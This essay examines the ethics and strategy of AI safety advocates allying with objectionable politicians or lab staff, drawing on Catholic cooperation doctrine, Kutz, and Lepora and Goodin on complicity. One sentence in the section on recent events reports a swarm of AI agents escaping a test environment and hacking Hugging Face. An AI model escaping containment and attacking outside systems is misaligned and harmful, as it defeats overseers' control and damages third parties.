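# Allies, Labs and Protest: the Ethics and Strategy of Cooperation in AI Safety Advocacy

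## The people involved and the choices they face

AI safety advocates work publicly or politically to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them chiefly fear a loss of control, in which AI systems more capable than humans pursue goals nobody intended and kill or disempower humanity. They include scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer who used to work at Google, and campaign groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI. They are in dispute with the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

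The labs have far more money than the advocates, so the advocates need partners. Many of the politicians and organisations willing to challenge the labs hold other views that advocates find objectionable. The labs also employ many of the people who best understand the danger. Advocates disagree about whether to work with either group, partly because they disagree about what should happen to the labs.

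### Make the labs safer, regulate them or stop them

Some advocates mainly want to make the labs safer. They work, often as lab employees, on ways of testing and monitoring models and on alignment, the science of getting AI systems to act on the goals people intend. Others want governments to set binding standards. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the law should forbid a company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. It also argues that the company's case for safety should be at least as detailed as the ones regulators now ask for in nuclear power or commercial flight. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

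A third group wants the labs to stop. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal, says in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* that regulation is not enough and that the world needs an immediate and indefinite moratorium on frontier AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar make a similar demand in a bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place. The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, so some existing models might arguably qualify.

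Capability restraint means slowing, limiting or halting the development of more powerful AI. Carlsmith distinguishes individual from collective forms. A lab restrains itself individually when it uses a lead over its rivals to do safety work, or when it drops out of the race. Restraint is collective when several parties slow down together, for example because of a domestic law or a treaty. A lab can restrain itself without anyone's permission, but this doesn't stop other labs from carrying on.

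In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the campaigning nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reduces the disagreement to two camps. One wants to race to superintelligence safely, because it believes somebody will build it anyway, and the other wants no race. He cites two public statements as evidence. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but none of the chief executives of the US frontier companies signed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence when Tegmark offered it to them.

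Several readers thought this too crude, and *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a separate reply, calls the framing counterproductive. One commenter suggested sorting people by what they think is feasible. Some think nobody can stop the race, so they try to make superintelligence safe. Others think nobody can make it safe under race conditions, so they try to stop the race. A third group is unsure and wants both efforts to have enough resources. This seems a better way to sort people, since a signature shows only what an executive was willing to sign at the time. By September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were both calling for a slower pace, though Amodei said explicitly that "pacing" did not mean stopping.

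A simple model in Carlsmith's essay shows how much depends on whether mutual restraint is feasible. Two countries can each rush to build superintelligence or hold back. If yours builds it first, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60%, and if neither rushes, it is 10%. If the rival is certain to rush, holding back raises the risk from 50% to 60% and leaves the rival in charge if humanity survives. But if the rival will hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and building superintelligence first may well not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does.

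The numbers are only illustrative, and Carlsmith concedes that the model fails if one player does not believe in the danger and will rush regardless. President Trump, who has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, may be such a player. But the model does explain why two advocates with the same values and the same fear of extinction can end up on opposite sides of a lab's front door. They need only guess differently about what everyone else will do. (Carlsmith, for one, wants serious effort on restraint and rejects the view that advocates should all but abandon technical safety work for its sake.)

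### Shared fears and unshared values

Campaigners against an industry usually expect the people inside it to deny the harm. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who came from environmental politics, draws this lesson from the oil companies and thinks advocates should not trust the AI industry either. The analogy is awkward because people worried about AI catastrophe helped to create the labs. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the risk to a wide readership, was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI, and Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic as a safety-first company. In a survey recounted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, said that if people very concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, an observer might suspect that something was going wrong.

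The fear persists among the staff. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. They warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who went further and described a "deadly race" that no actor is willing to leave unilaterally.

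Not all these people advocate a slowdown. They asked for the ability to slow development, without asking anyone to use it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows how far the signatories differ. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach is better than a panicked one. Other people may support the statements but not sign for fear of harming their careers. Tegmark reports that an employee of a top company would have signed the 2025 statement if not for the professional consequences. A commenter writing as an OpenAI employee doubted that anyone there would suffer for signing, but refused to sign, arguing that a ban on something nobody has defined would push development into secrecy.

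Outside the labs, many people want to restrain the companies, often for reasons that have little to do with extinction. In The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, Tim Estes, who founded a company that uses AI to make the internet safer for children, describes a "new right" that wants to protect blue-collar jobs and a pro-family wing that starts from human dignity. On the left, Sanders objects to the power of billionaires. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes an "AI ethics" camp concerned with biased systems, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Some of its members regard talk of extinction as a distraction from harms that AI is already doing. A safety advocate might support a particular bill alongside any of these people but agree with them on little else.

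### How the question became urgent

Until recently, AI safety advocates worked mostly out of public view. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an "inside game" of jobs in labs, governments and think tanks, and credits it with results including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and parts of the European Union's AI Act. But Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act.

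Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry and oppose the others. It is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, and its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By the spring of 2026 the network had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million.

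Advocates turned to public protest and broader alliances. A few went on hunger strike in 2025, some of them outside the labs. In January 2026 about 90 political, religious and union figures met in New Orleans, and in March the Future of Life Institute published the resulting principles. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists backers ranging from the American Federation of Teachers to the Congress of Christian Leaders. Protesters also gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March. In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Safety-minded researchers were leaving the labs, including Josh Engels of Google DeepMind in August and Jacob Coxon of Anthropic in September. The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* mentions both. Within about a week of Coxon's resignation, Amodei had called for a slowdown, and Sanders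 and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, had spoken from the same stage at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington.

By then the public was receptive. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that used random samples, all of which found more negative than positive views of AI. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of over five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. Both parties shared the concern (56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans). *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% said AI is developing too fast.

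It is less clear how far this helps the advocates. In a September poll, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give when a pollster raises the subject. Transformer reports that when the Seismic Foundation asked people in 2025 to compare their worries about AI, existential risk came last in every demographic group. Respondents to the poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted AI slowed, but very few wanted it stopped, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Many people want the labs restrained, but they do not share the advocates' priorities, and advocates who want their votes will mostly have to work through organisations focused on other issues.

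### Four options

An advocate who meets a possible partner, whether a politician or a lab, can do roughly four things.

- **Ally** with them, acting jointly for a shared aim. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute did this when signing an open letter to Trump alongside Bannon and the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, which The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* describes. The letter asked for mandatory safety tests before frontier models ship.
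- **Engage critically**, which means advising them, testing their products or even working for them while remaining free to object. The nonprofits Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards dealt with lab staff from outside when they helped to organise the employees' statement.
- **Keep apart**, refusing joint events, money or jobs. The organisers of the New Orleans meeting deliberately left out the industry, whose influence, one of them told reporters, had dominated earlier discussions; Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears* contrasts this with a 2017 conference that included technology executives.
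- **Protest**, putting public pressure on them. Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, reasoning that a company can ignore a one-day demonstration but not somebody who comes back every day.

Few people stick to one approach. The Future of Life Institute allied itself with unions and conservatives and excluded the labs from a meeting in New Orleans, yet its co-founder had personally asked the labs' chief executives for their signatures months earlier. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, met Sanders in February 2026 and spoke at the San Francisco protest in March. Coxon spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned publicly, and within a week was on the same programme as Sanders and Bannon, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*.

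Pursuing one option can make another harder. Lab researchers may be less willing to talk to a group that pickets their building, and the picketers may see a group that lab staff trust as compromised. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks the advocates' best assets are their expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that they could lose both through a badly run popular movement. Alexander McCoy, who runs left-wing outreach for the advocacy group Humans First, replies in effect that Congress will legislate anyway and will listen to whichever organised constituencies turn up.

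### Objectionable views and objectionable employers

People often discuss unsavoury allies and lab employees together, as two cases of keeping bad company. They raise different problems.

When an ally has objectionable views, any wrong the ally does usually falls outside the shared cause. A critical report by Spitfire News notes that an organiser of Humans First praised the AI framework of Senator Marsha Blackburn, who has also promoted an online child safety bill while hinting heavily that it would protect children from becoming transgender. If Blackburn is wrong about that, she would be just as wrong had no safety advocate ever supported her framework, and safety tests for AI models would not harm transgender children. The advocate should worry about spillover, because joint action may give the ally respectability or strength to use elsewhere and may lead others to think the advocate approves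 of the ally's views.

A lab employee may agree with the advocate about extinction, and about everything else, and still work on making models more powerful. The worry is that the employee contributes to the harm the campaign exists to prevent. How much the employee contributes depends on the job. An engineer who trains larger models clearly adds to capabilities, whereas a safety researcher may reduce the danger or, as critics of "safetywashing" suspect, may mostly improve the company's reputation. It also depends on what would happen if the employee left, since somebody less careful might take the post.

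It matters little whether a senator who votes for safety tests believes in extinction risk, since the vote is the same either way. But a lab employee who sincerely believes in the risk can still be accused of contributing to it, and the belief arguably makes the accusation worse, because the employee cannot plead ignorance.

Some objections to an ally concern both their wider politics and their position on AI. Bannon told the Washington assembly that the United States should remove all Chinese nationals from its labs, according to WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Many advocates would find that view objectionable in itself, and if restraint has to be international to work, an ally who wants to cut China off may be an obstacle to the shared aim as well as an embarrassment. Elon Musk presents both problems too. He has for years put the chance of AI "going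 bad" at 10 to 20%, and he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but he also founded the frontier lab xAI and spent heavily to elect Trump, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. Advocates who dislike Trump's politics would have that reason to hesitate over Musk's support, and xAI would be a reason even for those who voted for Trump.

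## Cooperation, endorsement and complicity

Critics who object that an advocate has worked with Steve Bannon or OpenAI may be objecting to cooperation, association, endorsement or complicity. Cooperation is acting together with someone, or in a way that helps them, and most of it is harmless. People can associate without doing anything together, for example by moving in the same circles or appearing on the same programme. Endorsement is the approval of a partner that an act of cooperation conveys to others. Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits.

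Endorsement and complicity can each occur without the other. An advocate who publicly forgives a lab for last year's reckless release has endorsed something, but forgiving the release cannot have helped cause it. A campaigner who detests the same lab but pays for its chatbot contributes a little money without endorsing anything, at least if nobody knows about the subscription.

Chiara Lepora, who works for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin also distinguish complicity from greater and lesser involvement in *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a short summary of their book. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a co-principal and bears full responsibility. People whose involvement has no causal effect, such as those who pardon a wrong wholly in the past, are less than complicit, though they may deserve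 criticism on other grounds.

Complicity also requires a wrong to contribute to. Someone who expects rival countries to race regardless may think that a careful lab is right to build superintelligence first, and would therefore deny that its staff are complicit in anything. No theory of complicity can refute that view, and the three accounts below apply only if the lab, or the politician, is in fact doing wrong.

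### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic theologians have worked on the problem for about four centuries. Flannery (2021), in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, traces the distinction between formal and material cooperation to a tradition that developed in the century before 1679, when Pope Innocent XI condemned a proposition on the subject. Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century theologian, gave the distinction the wording that later textbooks followed.

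In this literature "cooperation" has a special sense. It means involvement in somebody else's wrongdoing, as opposed to working together for a good end. Cooperation is formal if the cooperator shares the wrongdoer's bad will, and material if the cooperator assists the bad action without intending it. The theologian Germain Grisez, in *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing*, illustrates this with two police officers who have orders to stop anti-abortion campaigners from talking to women outside a clinic. George has invested in the clinic and wants it to make money. Jane opposes abortion but is afraid of losing her job. They do the same thing on the pavement, but George cooperates formally and Jane only materially. (Grisez takes it that abortion is wrong. The distinction doesn't depend on that.)

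On this view, formal cooperation is always wrong. Alphonsus allowed material cooperation if the act is good or indifferent in itself and the cooperator has a just reason, proportionate to the gravity of the wrong and the closeness of the help. Later writers classified material cooperation by how close it is to the wrong. It is immediate when the cooperator's act has the same object as the wrongdoer's, and Health Progress, a Catholic Health Association magazine, treats this as wrong except in some cases of duress. All other material cooperation is mediate, and is either proximate or remote. Health Care Ethics USA, from the same association, gives the examples of a nurse who sedates a patient before an abortion (proximate) and a front-office nurse who fills in the admission forms (remote).

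Someone who disapproves of a wrong can still cooperate in it formally, not just materially. Grisez imagines Christine, who manages an agency for temporary workers and wants a contract with a company that expects some of them to provide sexual services. Christine finds this repugnant, so she arranges for an escort service to supply the women and only passes the bills along. Grisez thinks she still cooperates formally, because her way of winning the contract requires the escort service to do its part. By the same reasoning, lab employees who hate the AI race may still be cooperating in it formally. To show otherwise, they would have to show that nothing they are trying to achieve depends on the dangerous model getting built.

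Even permissible cooperation has side effects that are easy to miss. In Grisez's example, Pedro buys produce for a grocery chain from growers who mistreat migrant workers. He does not intend the mistreatment, but dealing with the growers may make it seem less repugnant to him, and if he campaigns against it while still buying from them, nobody may take him seriously. His example may also lead other people to cooperate when they shouldn't. The Catholic tradition calls this effect on others scandal, which Bioethics in Brief's *Cooperation with evil* explains as a bad message that may encourage others to join in the wrong. Scandal is the nearest Catholic equivalent to a harmful endorsement, and more serious scandal requires a stronger reason for cooperating.

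### Kutz on taking part

Alphonsus's conditions suit cases where one person helps another, but in a large organisation hardly anyone's help makes a difference. Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) starts from the observation that the most far-reaching harms of modern life are produced collectively and rarely depend on any individual. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, no one bears much responsibility for these harms.

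Kutz's solution is his Complicity Principle, which holds people accountable for what others do when they intentionally participate in the wrong, and for what the group does together "independently of the actual difference I make". Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, explains that the principle rests on participatory intention, the intention to do one's part in something a group is doing. If one friend buys the wine for a picnic and another buys the cheese, each acts for the sake of the picnic, and each can say afterwards that "we" had one. Kutz applies the same reasoning to the wartime bombing of Dresden, where every airman took part in the raid even though one plane more or fewer might have changed nothing.

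Two of Kutz's examples resemble the situation of lab staff. In the first, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. He may be sceptical about what the company is doing, but he takes part in it by continuing to work with the company. In the second, Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, works in a university lab on a technology with likely military uses, and the Defense Department pays for the research. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she must have accepted a role in it.

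Pauer-Studer objects that this relies too heavily on psychology, since some people are so good at rationalising that they can mentally separate their own work from their employer's aims indefinitely. She would ask instead whether a person's description of the job is coherent, given the rules and aims that define the organisation. On either view, a lab employee who claimed to have no part in building AI would need to explain that claim.

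In *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, Lawford-Smith objects instead that Kutz's principle spreads accountability too far. In her example, Manu wants his workmates to be able to play rugby in the park, so he drives away some picnickers by shouting at them, kicking their plates and spitting in their salad. On her reading of Kutz, the players share accountability for the spitting, even though they knew nothing about it. She finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree.

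### Lepora and Goodin on degrees of blame

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, argue that someone can be complicit in a wrong without participating in it. In their view, people participate in a project from the inside but can contribute to it from the outside, as a householder does by giving money to the Boy Scouts without joining the troop. They think Kutz conflates the two. On their account, a person is complicit if they contribute to a wrong and know, or could and should have known, that they are doing so. They imagine a doctor who prescribes sleeping drugs to a woman, knowing that she will use them on her husband while she sees her lover. The doctor wants only the money, and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another. The doctor and the woman share no purpose, but the doctor is clearly complicit.

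How much blame the contributor deserves is a function of four factors:

- how bad the principal wrong is;
- how responsible the contributor is for the contributory act, which depends on whether the act was voluntary and on what the contributor knew, or should have known, about its effect and about the wrong;
- how large the contribution is;
- how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purposes.

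That is as far as Lepora and Goodin's general statement of the formula goes. Joseph Reagle's summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the arithmetic:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Someone who contributes to a wrong but bears no responsibility for doing so is not to blame, like a bank teller who opens the vault for robbers at gunpoint. A contributor who does not share the wrongdoer's purpose can still bear some blame, as the doctor does.

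The second half of the sum is odd because it ignores both how bad the wrong is and how much the person contributed. Suppose that each factor runs from 0 to 1, that the wrong is as bad as possible, and that everyone acts freely and knowingly. An engineer who dreads superintelligence but contributes 0.3 to building it scores 0.3. An enthusiast who contributes 0.01 and shares the lab's purpose to degree 0.4 scores 0.41. These numbers are invented, but it seems wrong that the enthusiast comes out worse after contributing a thirtieth as much. The formula is probably more useful as a checklist of factors than as a calculation.

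The size of a contribution has six components: its centrality, its closeness to the wrong in the causal chain, whether anyone can reverse it, its timing and repetition, the contributor's part in the planning, and how far the contributor and the wrongdoer respond to each other. Lepora and Goodin define centrality as the share of the possible ways the wrong could come about, weighted by probability, in which the contribution would be necessary. A back-up assassin therefore counts as a contributor even if the first assassin's shot kills, since the first gun might have jammed. The common defence that somebody else would have done the job bears on centrality, but not everybody accepts it. *An ethical defense of safer supply* describes Gregory Mellema's analysis, on which a person who sells a murderer the gun is complicit even if the murderer could have bought one elsewhere.

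The badness in the formula measures how bad the wrong is, not how much the wrongdoer is to blame. In one of the book's cases, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim does the worse thing by shooting her, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress. Similarly, a lab's chief executive who sincerely believes that racing is the safest course may have a partial excuse, but that excuse doesn't cover an employee who knows that racing is not the safest course.

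### A ladder of acts

The accounts are easier to compare when applied to particular acts. Roughly in order of increasing involvement, an advocate might consider signing the same letter as an objectionable ally, speaking at the same event, taking a donation, advising a lab, doing safety research there, or training its models.

There is nothing wrong with helping to bring about the safety tests that Jason Van Beek and Bannon requested in their joint letter to Trump, so the signatories shared no bad intention and did not formally cooperate in any wrongdoing. Under Kutz's principle, they would be accountable for the letter, but not for Bannon's wish to remove Chinese nationals from American labs, which was not part of it. On Lepora and Goodin's account, the signatories might have contributed very slightly to Bannon's other causes if the letter made him more respectable. Lawford-Smith's rugby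 case points to a danger, though. If one signatory promoted such a letter by abusing Chinese researchers, all the others would be accountable for the abuse under Kutz's principle as she reads it.

Speaking at the same event puts the advocate in the ally's company. Lepora and Goodin call habitually spending time with wrongdoers "consorting", and they count it as complicity only if it contributes to the wrong, for instance by encouraging it. The bigger worry is that the audience may take her presence as endorsement. Thomistica's *Some Simple Mistakes about Formal Cooperation* (2012) gives the example of a party guest, who can't shake a man's hand and then claim to have remained privately indifferent. Explicit praise is worse. The Catholic Catechism, as reproduced in *Formal and Material Cooperation in Evil*, counts praising or approving a sin as cooperating in it. But a speaker, unlike a signatory,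 can use her time on stage to say where she disagrees. Sharing a platform also doesn't commit her to any bargain, let alone a "rotten compromise", the kind that some philosophers think nobody should make whatever the gain.

When a lab donates to an advocate, the lab is helping the advocate rather than the reverse. The donation leaves the lab with less to spend on models, so the advocate contributes to the lab's conduct only if the lab gains something from it, such as a better reputation or a softer campaign. Like Pedro, the advocate risks minding the wrong less and losing credibility as a witness against it. The advocate may also owe something to the victims of that wrong. Lawford-Smith discusses benefiting from injustice as a separate source of responsibility, and cites Avia Pasternak's suggestion that people who knowingly seek out such benefits may owe the victims more than they gained.

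Advising a lab may reduce the wrong or add to it, depending on the advice, and an adviser can drift from one to the other. Grisez describes Helen, a secretary who types letters that she knows contain lies. This may be acceptable material cooperation. But to get ahead, Helen occasionally suggests amendments, and once an amendment makes a lie more believable, she is cooperating formally. An adviser who starts by finding flaws in a lab's safety case, and ends by making it more convincing without making the model any safer, has drifted in the same way. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, the adviser may also turn from a plan-taker, who follows somebody else's plan, into a plan-maker.

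The accounts differ most over safety research inside a lab. Kutz's treatment of Miriam suggests that safety researchers take part in the whole enterprise, whatever they personally hope to achieve. On the Catholic view, researchers who intend only to make models safer cooperate materially at most, and preventing a catastrophe is about as weighty a reason as anyone could have for doing so. Lepora and Goodin would look at what the research does, so research that lets the lab release or scale up a model sooner facilitates the wrong. Making the model less dangerous does not lower the score, because the formula has no negative contributions. That benefit counts only in deciding whether the contribution was justified overall.

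Kutz's verdict seems too quick here. Miriam's research supplies what the weapons need, whereas a safety researcher may be working against what makes the lab's conduct wrong. If the lab's wrong is recklessness, a researcher who makes it less reckless is not obviously participating in that wrong. This defence is weaker for a researcher whose main effect is to reassure regulators and recruits.

There is less disagreement about training the models. An engineer who trains dangerous systems may be a co-principal if the wrong is building them, since training is part of building, and contributes to the wrong if it is some later catastrophe. Lepora and Goodin consider two scientists working on a nuclear bomb, one who helps to devise the plan and another who does a technical job purely for pay, and they regard both as complicit. The Catholic distinction is harder to apply, because presumably nobody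 at a lab wants humanity to die out, so extinction would be an unintended side effect even for the chief executive. The bad will would have to be the willingness to build the system despite the risk, and the engineer shares at least the intention to build it, which makes the cooperation at best immediate.

Much of the disagreement between the accounts is about whether knowledge is enough for complicity. Lepora and Goodin hold that it is, but Kutz requires an intention to participate. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, proposes widening Kutz's principle to cover people who participate knowingly, which would bring the two accounts closer together.

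Lepora and Goodin also differ from Grisez on measurement. They suggest scoring a contribution from 0 to 100 as a weighted average of its six components. Grisez thinks such scoring is hopeless because there is no common standard for measuring the goods and harms at stake. He would have people list the reasons on each side and then judge which side has the stronger argument. Lawford-Smith prefers Lepora and Goodin's framework but admits that it is hard to apply, and America, a Jesuit magazine, cites the theologian Henry Davis's view that material cooperation is the most difficult principle in moral theology to apply.

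### Is everyone complicit?

If a knowing contribution is enough for complicity, almost everybody is complicit in something. The worry is that a charge that applies to everyone condemns no one. *Complicity at a distance* quotes Hannah Arendt on this point: "Where all are guilty, nobody is". Grisez points out that grocers cooperate materially with gluttony, letter carriers with the use of pornography and taxpayers with nuclear deterrence. *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil?* (Watt, 2021) calls cooperation in wrongdoing an everyday matter for all of us, and Dominic Farrell writes that virtually every economic actor frequently contributes to harming others without meaning to. Similarly, anyone who pays for a chatbot helps to fund the next model.

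One reply is that many contributors have an excuse. The law compels taxpayers to contribute, which makes them less responsible and so less blameworthy. Lawford-Smith tests Lepora and Goodin's account on shoppers who buy sweatshop clothes. She would also excuse people too poor to buy anything else, and perhaps people who already put all their efforts into another cause, such as climate change.

Another reply is that complicity comes in degrees, so a subscriber and an engineer may both be complicit, but to very different degrees. This is right in principle, but Lawford-Smith's results seem to weaken it. She finds that a single purchase is seldom central to the injustice and that shoppers have no part in the planning. But she still expects shoppers to score highly on contribution, because they buy often and usually can't undo the effect of a purchase. That looks like a fault in the averaging,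 since a person whose act is almost never necessary should not get a high score for repeating it.

A purchase that will probably make no difference can still have an expected effect. If a shop orders a hundred shirts after every hundred sales, a shopper has about a one in a hundred chance of triggering an order, so the expected effect of buying one shirt is one more shirt. By a similar calculation, chatbot subscribers contribute on average roughly what they pay, which is still a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier model.

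The best reply separates *pro tanto* blame, which rests on a single consideration, from blame all things considered. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies Lepora and Goodin's account to doctors at fertility clinics that push expensive extra treatments with little evidence behind them. A doctor who offers the treatments is complicit and has a case to answer, but may be able to answer it by challenging the practice, reducing their own part in it, or even just being open about that part, justifying it and raising concerns. Whether the doctor is to blame overall depends on this response. On this view, nearly everyone is complicit in something, but far fewer people deserve condemnation.

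Grisez thinks that paying taxes is a duty, and that people who cooperate materially for a good enough reason do no wrong at all. But Lepora and Goodin insist that a contribution to wrongdoing remains wrong in itself even when it is the right thing to do, as when an aid agency supplies a warlord because people will otherwise starve. (Philosophers call these "dirty hands" cases.) Albino Barrera, a theologian whose work Farrell discusses, finds the Catholic principle inadequate because it cannot explain how people who contribute only very slightly to a widespread market harm are complicit in it.

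The dispute affects what a lab employee still owes if the job is justified. Grisez thinks the employee should keep watching for side effects and leave if they come to outweigh the reason for doing the job. On Stanbury and colleagues' reading of Lepora and Goodin, the employee must also respond meaningfully to the wrong, such as by objecting to it, for as long as they contribute to it. Customers may owe something too. Lawford-Smith suggests that people have no duty to avoid complicity where doing so is impossible or too demanding, but that they ought to help alleviate the injustice.

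## Alliances with people whose views one finds objectionable

Few AI safety advocates would mind being slightly complicit in something if that prevented human extinction. The usual argument for working with objectionable people starts there:

1. Preventing an AI catastrophe matters far more than most of what the advocate and the ally disagree about.
2. The ally adds power that the campaign needs and can't easily get elsewhere.
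3. An ally need not be a friend. Two people can act together for one purpose and oppose each other on everything else.
4. The alliance does more good than harm overall.

People often leave the fourth premise unstated, but the argument fails without it.

Anyone who takes the risk seriously will find the first premise hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that a given alliance would help. With eight billion people alive, an alliance that lowers the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves eight million lives in expectation, which would justify working with people whose views one finds very objectionable. But an alliance that backfires and raises the chance by the same amount loses eight million lives in expectation. High stakes therefore make it more important to judge correctly whether an alliance helps.

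The second premise assumes that the ally wants the same thing. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". They certainly fear many of the same things. In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative who helped Beck write a book about automation and other threats shares nearly all of Sanders's fears, but expects to disagree with him about solutions and is reluctant to call for new regulation. Someone who shares a fear but opposes the law that would address it does not help the campaign for that law.

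The third premise is true as far as it goes, but it does not prevent spillover into the ally's other causes.

### The wartime alliance with the Soviet Union

Advocates who defend such alliances often cite America's alliance with Stalin in the Second World War. They argue that if someone offers to help save the world, one should accept, even if one finds them distasteful. Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the “tech oligarchs”* (2026) makes the same comparison, citing the unlikely alliance between Churchill and Stalin.

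The precedent does support the second and third premises. Most of the German soldiers killed in the war died fighting the Red Army, and Britain and the United States had no substitute for it. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Churchill promised to help the Russians but told the country that he would take back nothing he had said against communism.

The wartime alliance with Stalin differs from an alliance with Bannon over AI in two ways. Stalin had been content to divide Poland with Hitler in 1939, but once Germany attacked him, his survival depended on winning and nobody had to persuade him to fight. Superintelligence may threaten Bannon's survival too, but that gives him a reason to help only for as long as he believes it. The wartime allies also knew they had finished in Europe when Berlin fell, whereas governments would have to maintain a pause on AI development for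 years, probably through several elections.

The alliance also badly harmed people who had no say in it. At Yalta in 1945, the British and Americans agreed to return Soviet citizens whom their armies had liberated, and they sent many back by force, some to labour camps or execution. Much of Eastern Europe then spent four decades under governments imposed by Moscow. The alliance may still have been right, because the alternative might have been a Nazi Europe, but even a justified alliance can be terrible for third parties. Advocates who cite it as a precedent should ask whom their own alliance could harm. If the allies are American nationalists, immigrants are the obvious candidates.

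### The National Conservatism conference

These arguments peaked in September 2025, after the fifth National Conservatism conference, or NatCon, an annual gathering of the nationalist right. About 1,200 people registered, many of them government staff, and the speakers included Senator Josh Hawley and several senior members of the Trump administration.

One of the speakers was Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico who has long been active in AI safety circles. He posted the text of his talk on the forum LessWrong, and *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025) explains why he went. He wrote that most AI safety advocates lean left and were ignoring possible allies in the party that held the presidency and both houses of Congress, while investors who wanted faster AI development already had some influence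 in the White House.

Miller had noticed that many people seem unconcerned when he talks about extinction, which they find speculative or distant. He therefore spent most of the talk on how superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion even if humanity survived. He fitted each point to his nationalist audience. He said that AI tutors would teach children "Bay Area leftist" values, and that anyone worried about immigrants outbreeding the native population should consider how fast AIs can copy themselves. He called for strict regulation, treaties and a campaign to stigmatise the developers as traitors and apostates. He also told the audience that their country and China were racing off the same cliff and could agree to stop.

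Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025) recounts that Miller also confronted the chief technology officer of Palantir, a defence software company, at another session. There, he said that the AI industry shares virtually no ideology with national conservatism. In his closing remarks, Bannon allowed that AI could have tremendous benefits but said that nobody understood the downside. He did not want people "on the spectrum" in Silicon Valley, whose loyalty to the United States he doubted, making decisions for Americans. The crowd applauded the insult, in which many AI safety researchers would have recognised themselves.

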